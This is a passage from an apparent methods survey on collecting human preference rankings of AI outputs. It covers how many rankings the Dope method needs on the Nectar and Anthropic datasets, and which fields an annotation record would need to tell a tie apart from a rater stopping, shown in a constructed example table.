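
On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset with five answers each, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the best result any other method reached with 500. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset with two answers each, it needed 300 instead of 1,000. In both tests, a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the real data generated the rankings, and it always ranked the whole list. Real raters may not finish the lists that Dope selects, because outputs that differ in many ways can be hard to compare. A developer could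 run a pilot to measure how many choices raters make on each kind of list, and plan for that number. Because the plan uses only known features, the lists it leaves out are missing at random.

### What a dataset should record

Existing datasets differ in how well they separate a tie from a stop. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one label for "both bad" and "cannot judge", so later users can't tell them apart. The instructions for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, have separate labels for two good answers, two bad answers and a prompt that makes no sense. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) stores "not sure" separately from "skipped", which means the rater gave no answer within eight seconds.

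The order of the questions also matters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic voices and locked each rater's overall choice before asking for detailed ratings. This keeps the detailed ratings from changing the choice, and would also make it easy to time the choice alone.

The list of reasons for not choosing can be short. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes people who can't decide because the options are too similar, neither is good enough, or both are attractive. An interface for AI outputs should add "I don't know enough" and "I want to stop here". The next table, a constructed example, shows the fields that would distinguish a tie between C and D from a rater stopping before reaching them.

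| Field | Tie | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rater (anonymous ID) | 17 | 18 |
| Outputs shown, in screen order | C, A, D, B | B, D, A, C |
| Instruction | stop when you like | stop when you like |
| How the instruction was assigned | at random, 1 in 3 | at random, 1 in 3 |
| Recorded order | A, B, then C and D tied | A, B |
| Left below the ranked outputs | none | C, D |
| Skipped without a judgment | none | none |
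| How the ranking ended | finished | rater stopped |
| Stated reason | too similar | don't know enough |
| Seconds for each choice | 20, 35, 50 | 25, 40 |
| Chance of a follow-up | none | 1 in 3 |
| Follow-up answer | – | D over C, slightly |

The follow-up answer needs its own field because the rater gave it only when asked. Merging it into the recorded order would show later users a complete ranking and hide that the rater had wanted to stop.

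The file should also keep each person's answer instead of an average, because an average of 50% could mean either that the raters were all indifferent or that they disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes these two cases.
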